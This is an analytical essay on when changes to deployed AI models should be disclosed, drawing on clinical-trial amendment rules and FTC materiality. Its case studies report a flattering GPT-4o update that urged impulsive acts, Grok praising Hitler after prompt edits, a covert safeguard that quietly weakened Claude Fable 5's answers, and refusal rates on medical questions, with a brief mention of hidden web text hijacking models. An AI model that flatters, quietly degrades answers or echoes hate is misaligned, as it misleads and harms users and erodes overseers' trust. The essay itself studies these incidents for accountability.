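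According to Penn State's *Reporting Under IND (Protocol Amendments)*, the sponsor of a US medical device trial can wait until the annual report to disclose a minor change to the protocol if the change does not affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the soundness of the plan, or the subjects' rights, safety or welfare.

In the UK, the sponsor decides which tier a change belongs to. This is a weakness, since the sponsor wants to avoid delay, but the sponsor must document its reasons and the MHRA can audit them. If a sponsor wrongly claims Route B, the MHRA sends a letter explaining why and moves the application to a full Route A review.

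Two details of the procedure would be particularly useful for AI. When a sponsor puts several changes into one application, all of them must qualify for Route B or the whole application loses automatic approval. A ChatGPT update would likewise belong in the strictest tier that any of its changes required. The sponsor must also list, in its cover letter for a substantial modification, the minor changes it has already made, even unrelated ones. This periodic list gives the authorities some protection against small changes adding up unnoticed.

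Enough changes can turn a trial into a different one. UK sponsors have to consider whether a modification departs so far from the original approval that they should apply for a new trial. An AI developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to give an altered model a new name.

### When the change comes first

Waiting 35 days for approval could harm participants who are in danger, so US and EU rules let sponsors act first. The US rule lets a sponsor make a change immediately to eliminate "an apparent immediate hazard to subjects" if it notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the IRB afterwards. Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* requires the sponsor and the doctors to act when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor must then notify the authorities.

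The exception lets the sponsor act first, but the sponsor must still report the change. The UK's 2025 regulations lengthened the reporting period for urgent safety measures from three days to seven. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* describes one American board that allows five business days for device studies and fourteen for others, and expects such changes to be rare. The board asks for two reports, one explaining what happened and why the change could not wait, and another describing the change to the protocol.

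Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor should also find the cause of the hazard and consider whether the protocol needs a permanent amendment. This matters because emergency measures are often crude. For example, stopping all doses prevents overdoses but leaves people untreated.

AI developers would need an exception like this, since they can edit a system prompt in minutes and sometimes should. They might be tempted to call an ordinary fix an emergency, but limiting the exception to hazards to people would help prevent that. The exception would then cover an edit to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, but not an edit to stop it from talking about goblins.

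### What participants need to hear

The rules have separate tests for telling the regulator about a change and for telling participants. Under the US regulation on informed consent, 45 CFR 46.116, the consent process should include, where appropriate, a promise to tell participants about significant new findings that may relate to their willingness to continue. The ICH guideline similarly requires timely communication of new information that "may be relevant" to whether they continue.

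This is closer to the securities test, because it depends on a decision someone has to make. But the bar is lower, because the consent rules use "may", much like the "might" that the Supreme Court rejected in *TSC*. The lower bar seems reasonable, since a participant risks more than money and one trial produces far less news than a large company.

The two tests can give opposite results. If a sponsor adopts a different statistical method, the data could become less reliable, so the regulator may need to know, but most participants would not care. If another company's drug for the same disease goes on sale halfway through the trial, participants may want to leave and take it, even though the protocol has not changed.

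A threshold that covers only changes would miss the second case. Suppose a developer discovers that its chatbot has been encouraging some users' delusions since launch. Users would want to know, but a rule about material changes would not require disclosure because the developer has changed nothing. A participant-style test would cover this discovery.

Telling participants about a change is also different from asking for their consent again. Under the guideline, the research team must assess whether new information calls for re-consent, and whether it is relevant to existing participants or only to new ones. For example, someone who has finished treatment may not need to hear that future participants will have an extra blood test.

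Regulators also control how researchers give participants new information. The UK Health Research Authority's *Update to amendment terminology* lists significant changes to participant information sheets as substantial modifications in themselves. In a letter about new risk information in trials, the US health department likewise said that an institutional review board must approve revised consent documents before researchers use them, except where an immediate hazard makes that impossible.

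### How often sponsors cross the threshold

Most clinical trials have at least one substantial amendment, according to the best figures, which come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston. Tufts examined 952 protocols in 2022 and found that three-quarters had at least one, up from 57% in 2015, according to CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows*.

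The number of amendments per protocol has risen too. Cole and Thurmond (2026) give an average of 3.3 in *Navigating Protocol Amendments*. The average was 3.5 in Phase III, where trials are largest, and Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023) puts the increase across all phases at nearly 60% in seven years.

Ethics committees have to review substantial amendments as well as new studies. In 2021/22 the UK's 64 committees reviewed 2,674 new studies and 7,175 substantial amendments, according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, a review of 100 publicly funded trials. That is about 2.7 amendments for every new study, and an average of 112 for each committee.

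Applied Clinical Trials reported that an earlier Tufts study estimated the median direct cost of implementing one substantial amendment at $141,000 in Phase II and $535,000 in Phase III. A Phase III trial with 3.5 amendments would therefore spend roughly $1.9 million on them. The figure is rough because it multiplies a median from one study by an average from another.

Sponsors in the earlier study judged that 25% of their amendments were completely unavoidable and 30% somewhat unavoidable, and that better planning could have avoided the other 45%. Unavoidable causes included new safety data and requests from regulators. The avoidable share may have fallen since, as IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that sponsors considered 77% of amendments unavoidable by 2022. Sponsors were judging their own planning in these surveys, so the avoidable share could be higher than they reported. IntuitionLabs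 also reports that sponsors now take an average of 260 days from identifying the need for an amendment to final approval.

The $535,000 is the cost of putting an amendment into effect, which in a large trial means changing what staff do at every hospital. Publishing a dated release note is much cheaper, although the developer would still have to test each change well enough to describe it. The Tufts figures are therefore a strong argument against making AI developers seek approval for every notable change, but a weaker one against a low threshold for disclosure.

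The burden on readers would also remain. Chatbot users, unlike a committee that receives 112 substantial amendments a year, have no duty to read about changes. A strict rule also doesn't guarantee full reporting. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, a study of research in Britain's National Health Service, cites a systematic review that compared trials' original plans with their final reports and found that changes were common but researchers under-reported them.

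### Agreeing on changes in advance

The ICH guideline suggests putting acceptable ranges into the original protocol, so that a sponsor can adjust within them without an amendment. For example, if the protocol allows a follow-up visit between day 25 and day 35, moving it from day 28 to day 30 changes nothing that the committee approved.

The FDA has developed this idea much further for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, the manufacturer of a device already on the market needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through retraining, this could mean a new review every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review. The EU AI Act has a similar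 rule for changes that a provider has determined in advance.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA expects a plan to have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, with pass marks for the tests. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers the combined effect of making them all.

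For an imaginary program that marks possible tumours on lung scans, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner. Before each release, the maker would test the program on 2,000 scans kept out of training. The new version would have to find at least 92% of the tumours, raise no more than one false alarm for every two scans, and perform no worse than the old version on any brand of scanner.

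If the retrained program found 94% of the tumours but gave a false alarm on most scans, the maker could not release it under the plan and would have to fix it or apply to the FDA in the ordinary way. If the FDA had approved the program only for adults, using it on children would fall outside the plan because it would change the intended use. Any type of change that the plan did not describe would also fall outside it, even if the change improved the program.

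Under such a plan, as with a trial protocol, the manufacturer sets the pass marks before it has a finished product to sell, so it can't lower them to fit the results. The FDA still expects manufacturers to tell users, in updated labelling, about changes it approved in advance.

But the plan depends on a narrow intended use. Doctors can usually find out whether a scan contains a tumour, whereas there is no comparable way to establish how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager.

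### Applying the test to a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model lacks much of what the trial rules depend on. Its developer may publish a behaviour specification, but that document does not fix the weights, prompts and classifiers the way a protocol fixes a dose. The system also has no single purpose by which to judge whether a change is relevant. Unlike a trial, which ends, a chatbot may stay in service for years with changes every week.

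AI development usually has no equivalent of the ethics committee either. The ICH guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one from outside the medical sciences and one from outside the institution, and bars anyone who depends on the sponsor from voting. It also recommends that sponsors not have exclusive control of trial data, so that nobody can alter the data undetected. AI developers generally decide for themselves whether to release an update, and they control nearly all the records that could show its effects.

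Consent is also weaker. Trial participants receive an explanation, sign a form and can leave without penalty, whereas chatbot users click to accept terms of service. Other people, such as the patient of a doctor who consults a chatbot, may be affected without agreeing to anything or knowing that the model exists.

The evidence part of the test transfers much better. Developers publish safety evaluations, and companies run their own tests before building on a model. A change could count as material if it is likely to make those results unreliable for the system now in service. Nobody has to decide whether the new behaviour is better or worse, or what a typical user cares about, to apply this test. The biology update to Fable 5 would easily meet it.

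The tiers are easiest to assess with an example. Suppose a developer launches a general-purpose assistant in January and publishes its safety test results.

Suppose staff discover that the assistant has been quoting adult doses of a painkiller to parents asking about small children. Within an hour, they add a line to the system prompt forbidding it to give any doses for children. This change fits the urgent-safety exception. Under a rule like the UK's, the developer would have seven days to report the hazard, the new line and its plans for a permanent fix. It would need such a plan because the assistant can no longer tell parents the right dose for a sick child. The test for participants would also require the developer to try to reach the parents who received the wrong doses, which a log entry about "improved medical safety" would not do.

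In April the developer retrains the model with new examples and different weights on its reward signals. The January results might no longer apply, so the change may be material. But suppose the developer had published a plan in January that allowed monthly retraining within limits. Under the plan, the assistant must refuse between 2% and 4% of a fixed set of harmless medical questions and answer no more than 0.5% of a set of dangerous ones. If the new version refuses 3% of the harmless questions and answers 0.4% of the dangerous ones, the developer releases it and records the date and results. If it refuses 5% of the harmless questions, the developer has to hold it back or disclose the change in full before release.

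If the April update also gave the assistant a new personality, which the plan did not mention, the whole update would no longer qualify for the quick route. The limits could also miss a great deal. For example, a version that had begun to flatter its users would pass both tests. The developer of a tumour detector can list most of the ways it might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose assistant.

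In May the developer decides that the assistant will no longer advise people on how to reduce the risks of taking illegal drugs. There is no emergency, and the January plan did not cover the change. The change is likely to have a substantial impact on some users' safety, although people will disagree about whether it makes them safer. Some may take fewer drugs, while others may take them more dangerously. In a trial, a change like this would go through Route A, and an ethics committee could reject it.

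A disclosure threshold can require the developer to announce the rule before it takes effect, so that a drugs charity that sends people to the assistant has time to find an alternative. A message shown when the assistant refuses a request would reach only the users who need to know. Neither measure would let anyone outside the company stop the rule.

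## Which changes are value-relevant, and to whom

After the imaginary developer stopped its assistant from advising drug users, the assistant still had the knowledge to give the same advice. The change is value-relevant for that reason. If retraining had left the assistant unable to name a drug's side effects, it would have lost a skill instead.

An exact definition has to start from single requests. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to trade shares full-time. The assistant might encourage them, warn them, set out both sides or decline to advise. Call the request x, call each kind of answer k, and write p(k | x) for the probability that the system gives an answer of that kind. A change is value-relevant if, for some requests,

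p_new(k | x) ≠ p_old(k | x),

where both versions were able to give an answer of kind k, and the kinds differ in what the system prioritises, refuses, encourages or says on a contested matter. If the old version encouraged 10% of would-be traders and the new one encourages 25%, the change is value-relevant, because either version could have written the warning.

The definition sets no minimum size, so a rise from 10% to 10.1% would be value-relevant but hardly material. A change can also be material without being value-relevant. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, programmers got worse code, but the tool would still help them with the same tasks as before.

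"Able" refers to the whole deployed system. When Fable 5's biology screen passes a question to a weaker model, the user gets a worse answer because the system is withholding the stronger one. That is a partial refusal, even though it looks like a loss of skill. A change counts regardless of the developer's intentions, so quantizing a model to save money is value-relevant if it makes the model refuse more often.

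Only some security fixes are value-relevant. For example, some web pages contain hidden text that hijacks an AI model reading them. A patch that only blocks this changes who controls the system without changing how it treats its user. But if the patched model also refuses to summarise any article about hacking, the patch is value-relevant.

In accounting research, a figure has "value relevance" if it is statistically associated with a company's share price, but "value-relevant" has an unrelated meaning here.

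### Comparing the change with the specification

The easiest way to identify important changes is to compare each one with the developer's behaviour specification. A change would count as important if it contradicted the specification or required the developer to amend it. Anyone can read the specification, and the developer can apply the test before release without predicting how users will react.

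But the developer writes the specification. If it promises only a "helpful and balanced" assistant, almost no change to the model would contradict it, so the test would reward vagueness. Even a detailed specification leaves a lot open. A developer could halve how often its chatbot suggests seeing a doctor, and both versions might comply with a rule to recommend professional help "where appropriate". The test can also raise false alarms, because a developer may reword its specification without changing any model, as OpenAI may have done in August 2026.

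### Looking at how the model resolves conflicts

Most developers want their models to be both honest and kind. Two models can share those aims and still behave very differently when the aims conflict, so another approach is to check whether the model has changed which aim it prioritizes in those cases.

Suppose a user has spent six years on a dull novel and is about to pay $8,000 to have it printed. The developer writes 200 prompts like this and runs them on the old and new versions of its model. The old version mentions the dullness in 150 of its answers and the new one in 110, a fall from 75% to 55%. To check whether the new version has become worse at judging fiction, the developer presents the same chapters as a stranger's work. If both versions rate them equally dull, the new one can still detect the problem but is less likely to tell the author.

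This test finds changes that a specification would allow and that nobody could detect from a single answer. But there are too many possible conflicts to test them all, and the developer chooses which to try. A developer that tests honesty against kindness may never notice that its shopping assistant has begun to favour the developer's own products.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) offers some help with the choice. It treats alignment as fairness among the AI agent, the user, the developer and society, with none disproportionately favoured. A developer could at least write prompts for each pair of these parties whose interests may conflict. The shopping assistant would then fail the prompts that set the user's interests against the developer's.

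### Asking whether people would act differently

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading marketing, told Congress in an October 1983 letter that it treats a claim, omission or practice as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's "choice of or conduct regarding a product" (FTC, 1983).

The FTC, unlike the Supreme Court in *TSC*, bases materiality on a likely change in what people do, and it calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". Conduct includes more than buying, so someone who keeps her chatbot subscription but starts checking its medical answers with a pharmacist has changed hers.

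The FTC often presumes materiality instead of having to prove it. It does so for express claims, and for omissions when the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. Claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety count as material, and information about a product's central characteristics usually does. In other cases the FTC may want evidence, such as a reliable survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. A developer could adopt this list almost unchanged. A change in how a chatbot answers suicidal users would then count as material without survey evidence.

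The FTC judges a practice from the viewpoint of a reasonable consumer, so a baker need not disclose that its Danish pastry was made outside Denmark. If a company aims its product at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the standard becomes a reasonable member of that group. For a homework tutor sold to ten-year-olds, that would be a reasonable ten-year-old, who may not realise that a tutor that has become friendlier has also become less truthful.

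The test's weakness is that it depends on people having a choice. Those who never chose the product, or have no alternative to it, may be unable to act differently however much a change affects them. A change that makes a chatbot more flattering creates another difficulty, because it may weaken the judgement users need to respond to it.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its deception rules to AI, suggesting that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company could avoid this by disclosing repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and expect.

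Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agreed that consumers deserve to know about unexpected objectives but thought the FTC had departed from its own 1983 test. The FTC had inferred, partly from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", that the whole industry promises the best possible output, and then presumed that this promise was material. Under the 1983 statement, some implied claims require special caution. Sayyed thought materiality needed proof, particularly where a distortion affects only some outputs on contested topics.

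He also objected that the proposal was one-sided. Its examples of improper steering included "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempted limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the US constitution does not protect. A user who runs into an undisclosed safety refusal doesn't get what she asked for either. Sayyed argued that both kinds of steering require disclosure or neither does, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. This seems right for model changes too, because a threshold that covered only one side's politics would mostly be a way of influencing models' answers.

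He also objects that a question about a troubled marriage has no single accurate answer, so it is hard to say when a system has distorted one. This matters less for a rule about changes, because such a rule compares the new version with the old one, and neither has to be correct.

### Asking whether people could reasonably object

Some changes matter even if no customer would behave differently. A change to a chatbot's answer on assisted dying is one example, since thoughtful people disagree about the subject and a company has to choose some default. Binns connects disputes about algorithms with the old problem in political philosophy of how a society can have common rules when reasonable people disagree about the values behind them. He looks for an answer in public reason, roughly the idea that people should justify the rules they impose on one another in terms all of them could accept.

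Health services have tried to turn a similar idea into a procedure. If a hospital has ten ventilators and fifteen patients who need one, doctors might favour the sickest patients or those most likely to recover, and neither choice will satisfy everyone. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a standard called accountability for reasonableness, under which the hospital must publish the reasons for its choice. As quoted in *Who decides who goes first?*, the reasons must also be "ones that 'fair-minded' people can agree to be relevant".

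*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, lists the four conditions of this standard. The reasons for a decision must be relevant, those reasons must be public, people must be able to challenge the decision and get it revised, and someone must enforce the process. The aim is legitimacy, which *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes from rightness. People can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate while believing that the defendant did it.

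For AI models, the test might be that a change is material if it rests on a value judgement that fair-minded people affected by the change could reasonably dispute. Those people include some who have never used the product, and the developer doesn't have to decide who is right. The test would also call for the developer to publish its reasons, because a note that "responses on assisted dying have been updated" gives people no reasoning to accept or challenge.

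However, the test is very broad, because people can reasonably dispute even a chatbot's jokes or whether it should call adults by their first names. The test therefore needs a minimum level of importance, and setting that level is the problem it was meant to solve. A company might also object that, unlike a public hospital allocating care that people are entitled to, it sells a product, and dissatisfied users can go elsewhere.

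*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) rejects the company's view, arguing that AI already governs people as well as assisting them. It cites social media, where the public kept asking why a handful of firms should decide who gets seen, even as the systems improved. The argument is much stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for a small company's recipe assistant.

### Five audiences

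The tests differ partly because they suit different people.

| Audience | What a change could affect | A change they would want to know about | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Expected profit | A looser safeguard that invites lawsuits | Sell the shares |
| Ordinary user | How far to trust an answer | The chatbot agrees with them more often | Check answers, or leave |
| Developer building on the model | Whether a product still works as tested | The model answers medical questions that it used to refuse | Retest, rewrite prompts or switch models |
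| Affected non-user | Someone else's decision about them | A tenant-screening model treats gaps in employment more harshly | Complain, if they find out |
| Citizen | The information and arguments their society relies on | A new default on a political dispute | Criticise, campaign or vote |

The company that builds on the model is a better proxy for the other affected parties than the investor is, because it has test results to compare and a reason to read technical notes. But its interests can differ from theirs. For example, a landlord who pays for tenant screening may be pleased that the model has become stricter, while a rejected tenant can't switch to a different screening tool.

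A single threshold would therefore be too high for some audiences or too low for others. Giving each audience its own test and form of disclosure makes more sense. The company building the screening tool could receive a dated technical notice, while the tenant might need only a sentence in the rejection letter explaining that software scored the application and how to contest the score. The reasons for a change matter most to citizens, because they are judging how the developer uses its influence.

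### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The launch of Claude Fable 5 is a good test of these ideas, although its policy was in force from the first day and was not a later change. There was no earlier Fable 5, so one could compare the policy only with older models or with what Anthropic had led users to expect.

When Claude Fable 5 launched, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, along with attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. The launch post, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, promised, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

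Anthropic described the hidden restriction only in the system card. It covered work such as building the systems that train frontier language models or designing specialised chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original paragraph. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or adding a small set of retrained weights. It expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

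Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because its model might speed up AI development in general and, in particular, help rivals build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but relying on that ban alone would most benefit the companies most willing to break it.

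Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement Willison quoted after the reversal, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said an invisible one could have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake).

Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, thought Anthropic was misleading its users. In his Interconnects post, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to him "categorically misaligned AI". He also couldn't see why AI research lacked the visible classifier that biology had, and suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead.

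Goldman collected other complaints. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared for scientists who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent credibility to people who say AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

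*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, even if some were competitive. But it considered the original approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June. Requests that triggered the safeguard would go to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice, and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but did not estimate how many more.

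Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has described the visible safeguard since 11 June, and its changelog records the replacement. A later chapter still calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", which is closer to the critics' description than to Anthropic's.

The share of requests affected depends heavily on whose requests are counted. The policy affects 0.03% of all requests. Suppose these all come from 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sends the same amount of traffic, 0.03 / 0.1 = 30% of those organisations' requests would get a weakened answer. If they instead send ten times the average, they account for about 1% of traffic and the share is 3%. A rule that required disclosure when a policy affects 1% of all traffic would miss this one, because its share is more than thirty times smaller than the threshold. A rule based on 1% of any single customer's requests would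 catch it in both cases.

Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard is also evidence that the safeguard was material. The company expected some users to probe the safeguard if they could see it. It therefore expected the information to affect their conduct, which is the FTC's test for materiality. The SEC's accounting staff reasoned similarly about managers who deliberately keep errors below 5%.

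Even if a safeguard only works when its details are secret, the developer can tell users that it has been applied, just as a bank can tell a customer that it has blocked a payment without revealing its fraud rules. Without such a notice, a researcher who got deliberately poor code from Fable 5 might have concluded that her idea didn't work.

Whether the system card was adequate disclosure is harder to decide. In Anthropic's favour, the researchers most affected are more likely than most people to read system cards, and they soon noticed the paragraph. But the FTC judges the overall impression a company gives, and warns that accurate information in the text may not correct a misleading headline. Someone who read only the launch post would probably have thought that Fable 5 always told users when a safeguard had weakened an answer.

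The specification test is the least certain of the four. If a developer's specification says that its model must be open about declining to help, a covert downgrade seems to contradict it. The developer could reply that the surrounding system, not the model, caused the downgrade, and that the model concealed nothing. Users would not care about this distinction, so a specification should cover the whole deployed system. The policy clearly meets the other three tests, since it put slowing rival developers ahead of both helping the user and being candid, and fair-minded people did dispute it.

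The reversal, unlike the original policy, changed a released system. Suppose the visible classifier caught 0.1% of traffic because it also stopped some harmless requests. By share of traffic affected, the reversal would look more than three times as intrusive as the policy it replaced, although most critics considered it an improvement. An engineer whose harmless request now went to Opus 4.8 would have a reason to disagree with those critics.

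### Three harder cases

Suppose a developer lowers the refusal threshold for medical questions, so that its assistant declines at a suspicion score of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Out of 1,000 questions, 20 score above 0.8 and 70 score above 0.6, so refusals rise from 2% to 7%. The specification probably calls for care with medical advice, and both versions comply with that. The other tests all support disclosure, because the assistant now gives more weight to caution and less to usefulness, the FTC's approach treats health information as material, and a patient who can't afford a doctor could reasonably object.

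Users will notice the refusals when a developer tightens a medical safeguard, even if they don't know that the rule is new. Nobody will notice anything unusual when the developer loosens one, because an answer that the old version would have withheld looks like any other answer. Ordinary users therefore depend more on disclosure of loosened safeguards, even though tightening is likely to produce more complaints.

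Suppose an assistant's default answer to questions about rent control used to give arguments on both sides, and now begins by saying that most economists oppose it. The new answer may be accurate and more informative, and a specification that asks for balance might permit either answer. Few users would cancel a subscription over the change. Showing that it was material under the FTC's test would probably require evidence that it mattered to consumers, as Sayyed argued for distortions confined to contested topics.

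But if two million people ask the assistant about rent control before a referendum and 1% of them vote differently as a result, the change affects 20,000 votes. Citizens, including those who never use the assistant, therefore have a strong claim to hear about it. The developer should publish the old and new instructions and its reason for the change. It should do the same if it later removes the sentence about economists, because people could reasonably dispute that decision too.

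The last case is a fix that restores the behaviour the developer intended, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. The specification test misses such a fix because bringing the system back into line with the specification neither contradicts the document nor requires an amendment. But the change from the previous version may be large, and anyone who relied on the faulty version has a reason to know about it.

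Fable 5 is a milder example. In testing, it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Anthropic reported in the system card's summary that it had largely dealt with this problem, along with some weaknesses in child safety, by updating the system prompt of its own chat app, and that it was working on a fix in training for later models. Companies that use the model through the API write their own system prompts, so they would not get the update automatically, and a company running a counselling service on Fable 5 would need to know that the underlying weakness remains.

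A notice about a fix should describe the fault, list the products that still have it and give the dates when it was live. Someone who took a chatbot's advice in May can't tell from a June entry headed "improved responses" that the advice may have been bad.

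## Small changes that had large effects

Several incidents since 2025 and a growing number of experiments suggest that the size or type of a change to a model is often a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. This is a problem for input-based disclosure thresholds, which assume the opposite. Such a threshold might require a developer to disclose any new reward signal, or any retraining that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. These rules are simple, and they rely on information the developer is likely to have. Before a release, it usually knows more about what it has altered than about what the alteration will do, and it can't describe a fault it doesn't know about.

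### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding it was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

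OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are

candid: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.7 − 0.2w

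flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

Training favours the candid answer over the flattering one only while the weight w is below one third, so raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 makes training favour flattery. Someone who saw only the values of w would have no reason to think that this step of 0.05 mattered more than any other.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and deployed the update.

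The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A rule requiring disclosure of new reward signals would have covered this update, even though OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle. But most readers of the notice would have thought it was good news that ChatGPT was now trained on its users' ratings. The notice would have been most useful a few days later, when it would have given people who noticed the flattery a possible cause and the date of the update.

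### What Anthropic knew about Claude Code

Anthropic attributed complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three separate causes, and it had known a different amount about each.

Anthropic understood the effects of lowering the default reasoning effort fairly well. Its internal tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits, and it explained its reasons to users in the product. But it misjudged how much users would mind, and it restored the higher setting on 7 April, after nearly five weeks.

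Anthropic knew it had changed the system prompt but did not know what effect the change would have. The new 22-word instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it opens a file or runs a program, and capped most final answers at 100 words. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

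The remaining cause was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the tool cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

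A duty to disclose known changes would have covered the lower effort setting, and probably the prompt edit. Anthropic could have complied in good faith without disclosing the bug, by accurately describing the change it thought it had made. A company can't announce a fault it doesn't know about, but a rule can require it to report the fault once it finds it, and to keep a dated log of routine changes that outsiders can search when they suspect a fault.

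Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem before editing towards editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked to outsiders like a single, vague decline. A log of the changes would have helped separate them. InfoQ also quotes a commenter who thought it was deceptive to publish benchmark results and then change the prompt used to obtain them, and who wanted Anthropic to at least tell users when it did so.

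### Two edits to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. An update to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

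The change to Grok's system prompt bypassed xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Someone who evades an internal review is also unlikely to file a disclosure notice. An automatic public record of the prompt in use could have exposed the edit even if nobody reported it. xAI later promised something similar, saying it would publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily.

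A worse incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated some code that fed into Grok and accidentally brought back a set of obsolete instructions. Over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI blamed for the behavior after testing them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, which a careful reviewer might have flagged. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Either could appear in the style guide for a customer service bot, but xAI said that on X they led Grok to echo any hateful views already in the thread.

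Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised. He pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Prompt edits can also do much less than intended, even when made to the same product in the same week. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk as writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

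A chatbot can also go wrong without any edit. xAI found that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the internet when asked for its surname, because it had none. The search could turn up the viral "MechaHitler" meme, with what xAI called undesirable results (Willison, 2025). The web had changed, so a disclosure trigger based on the developer's own actions would not have applied.

### Narrow training, broad effects

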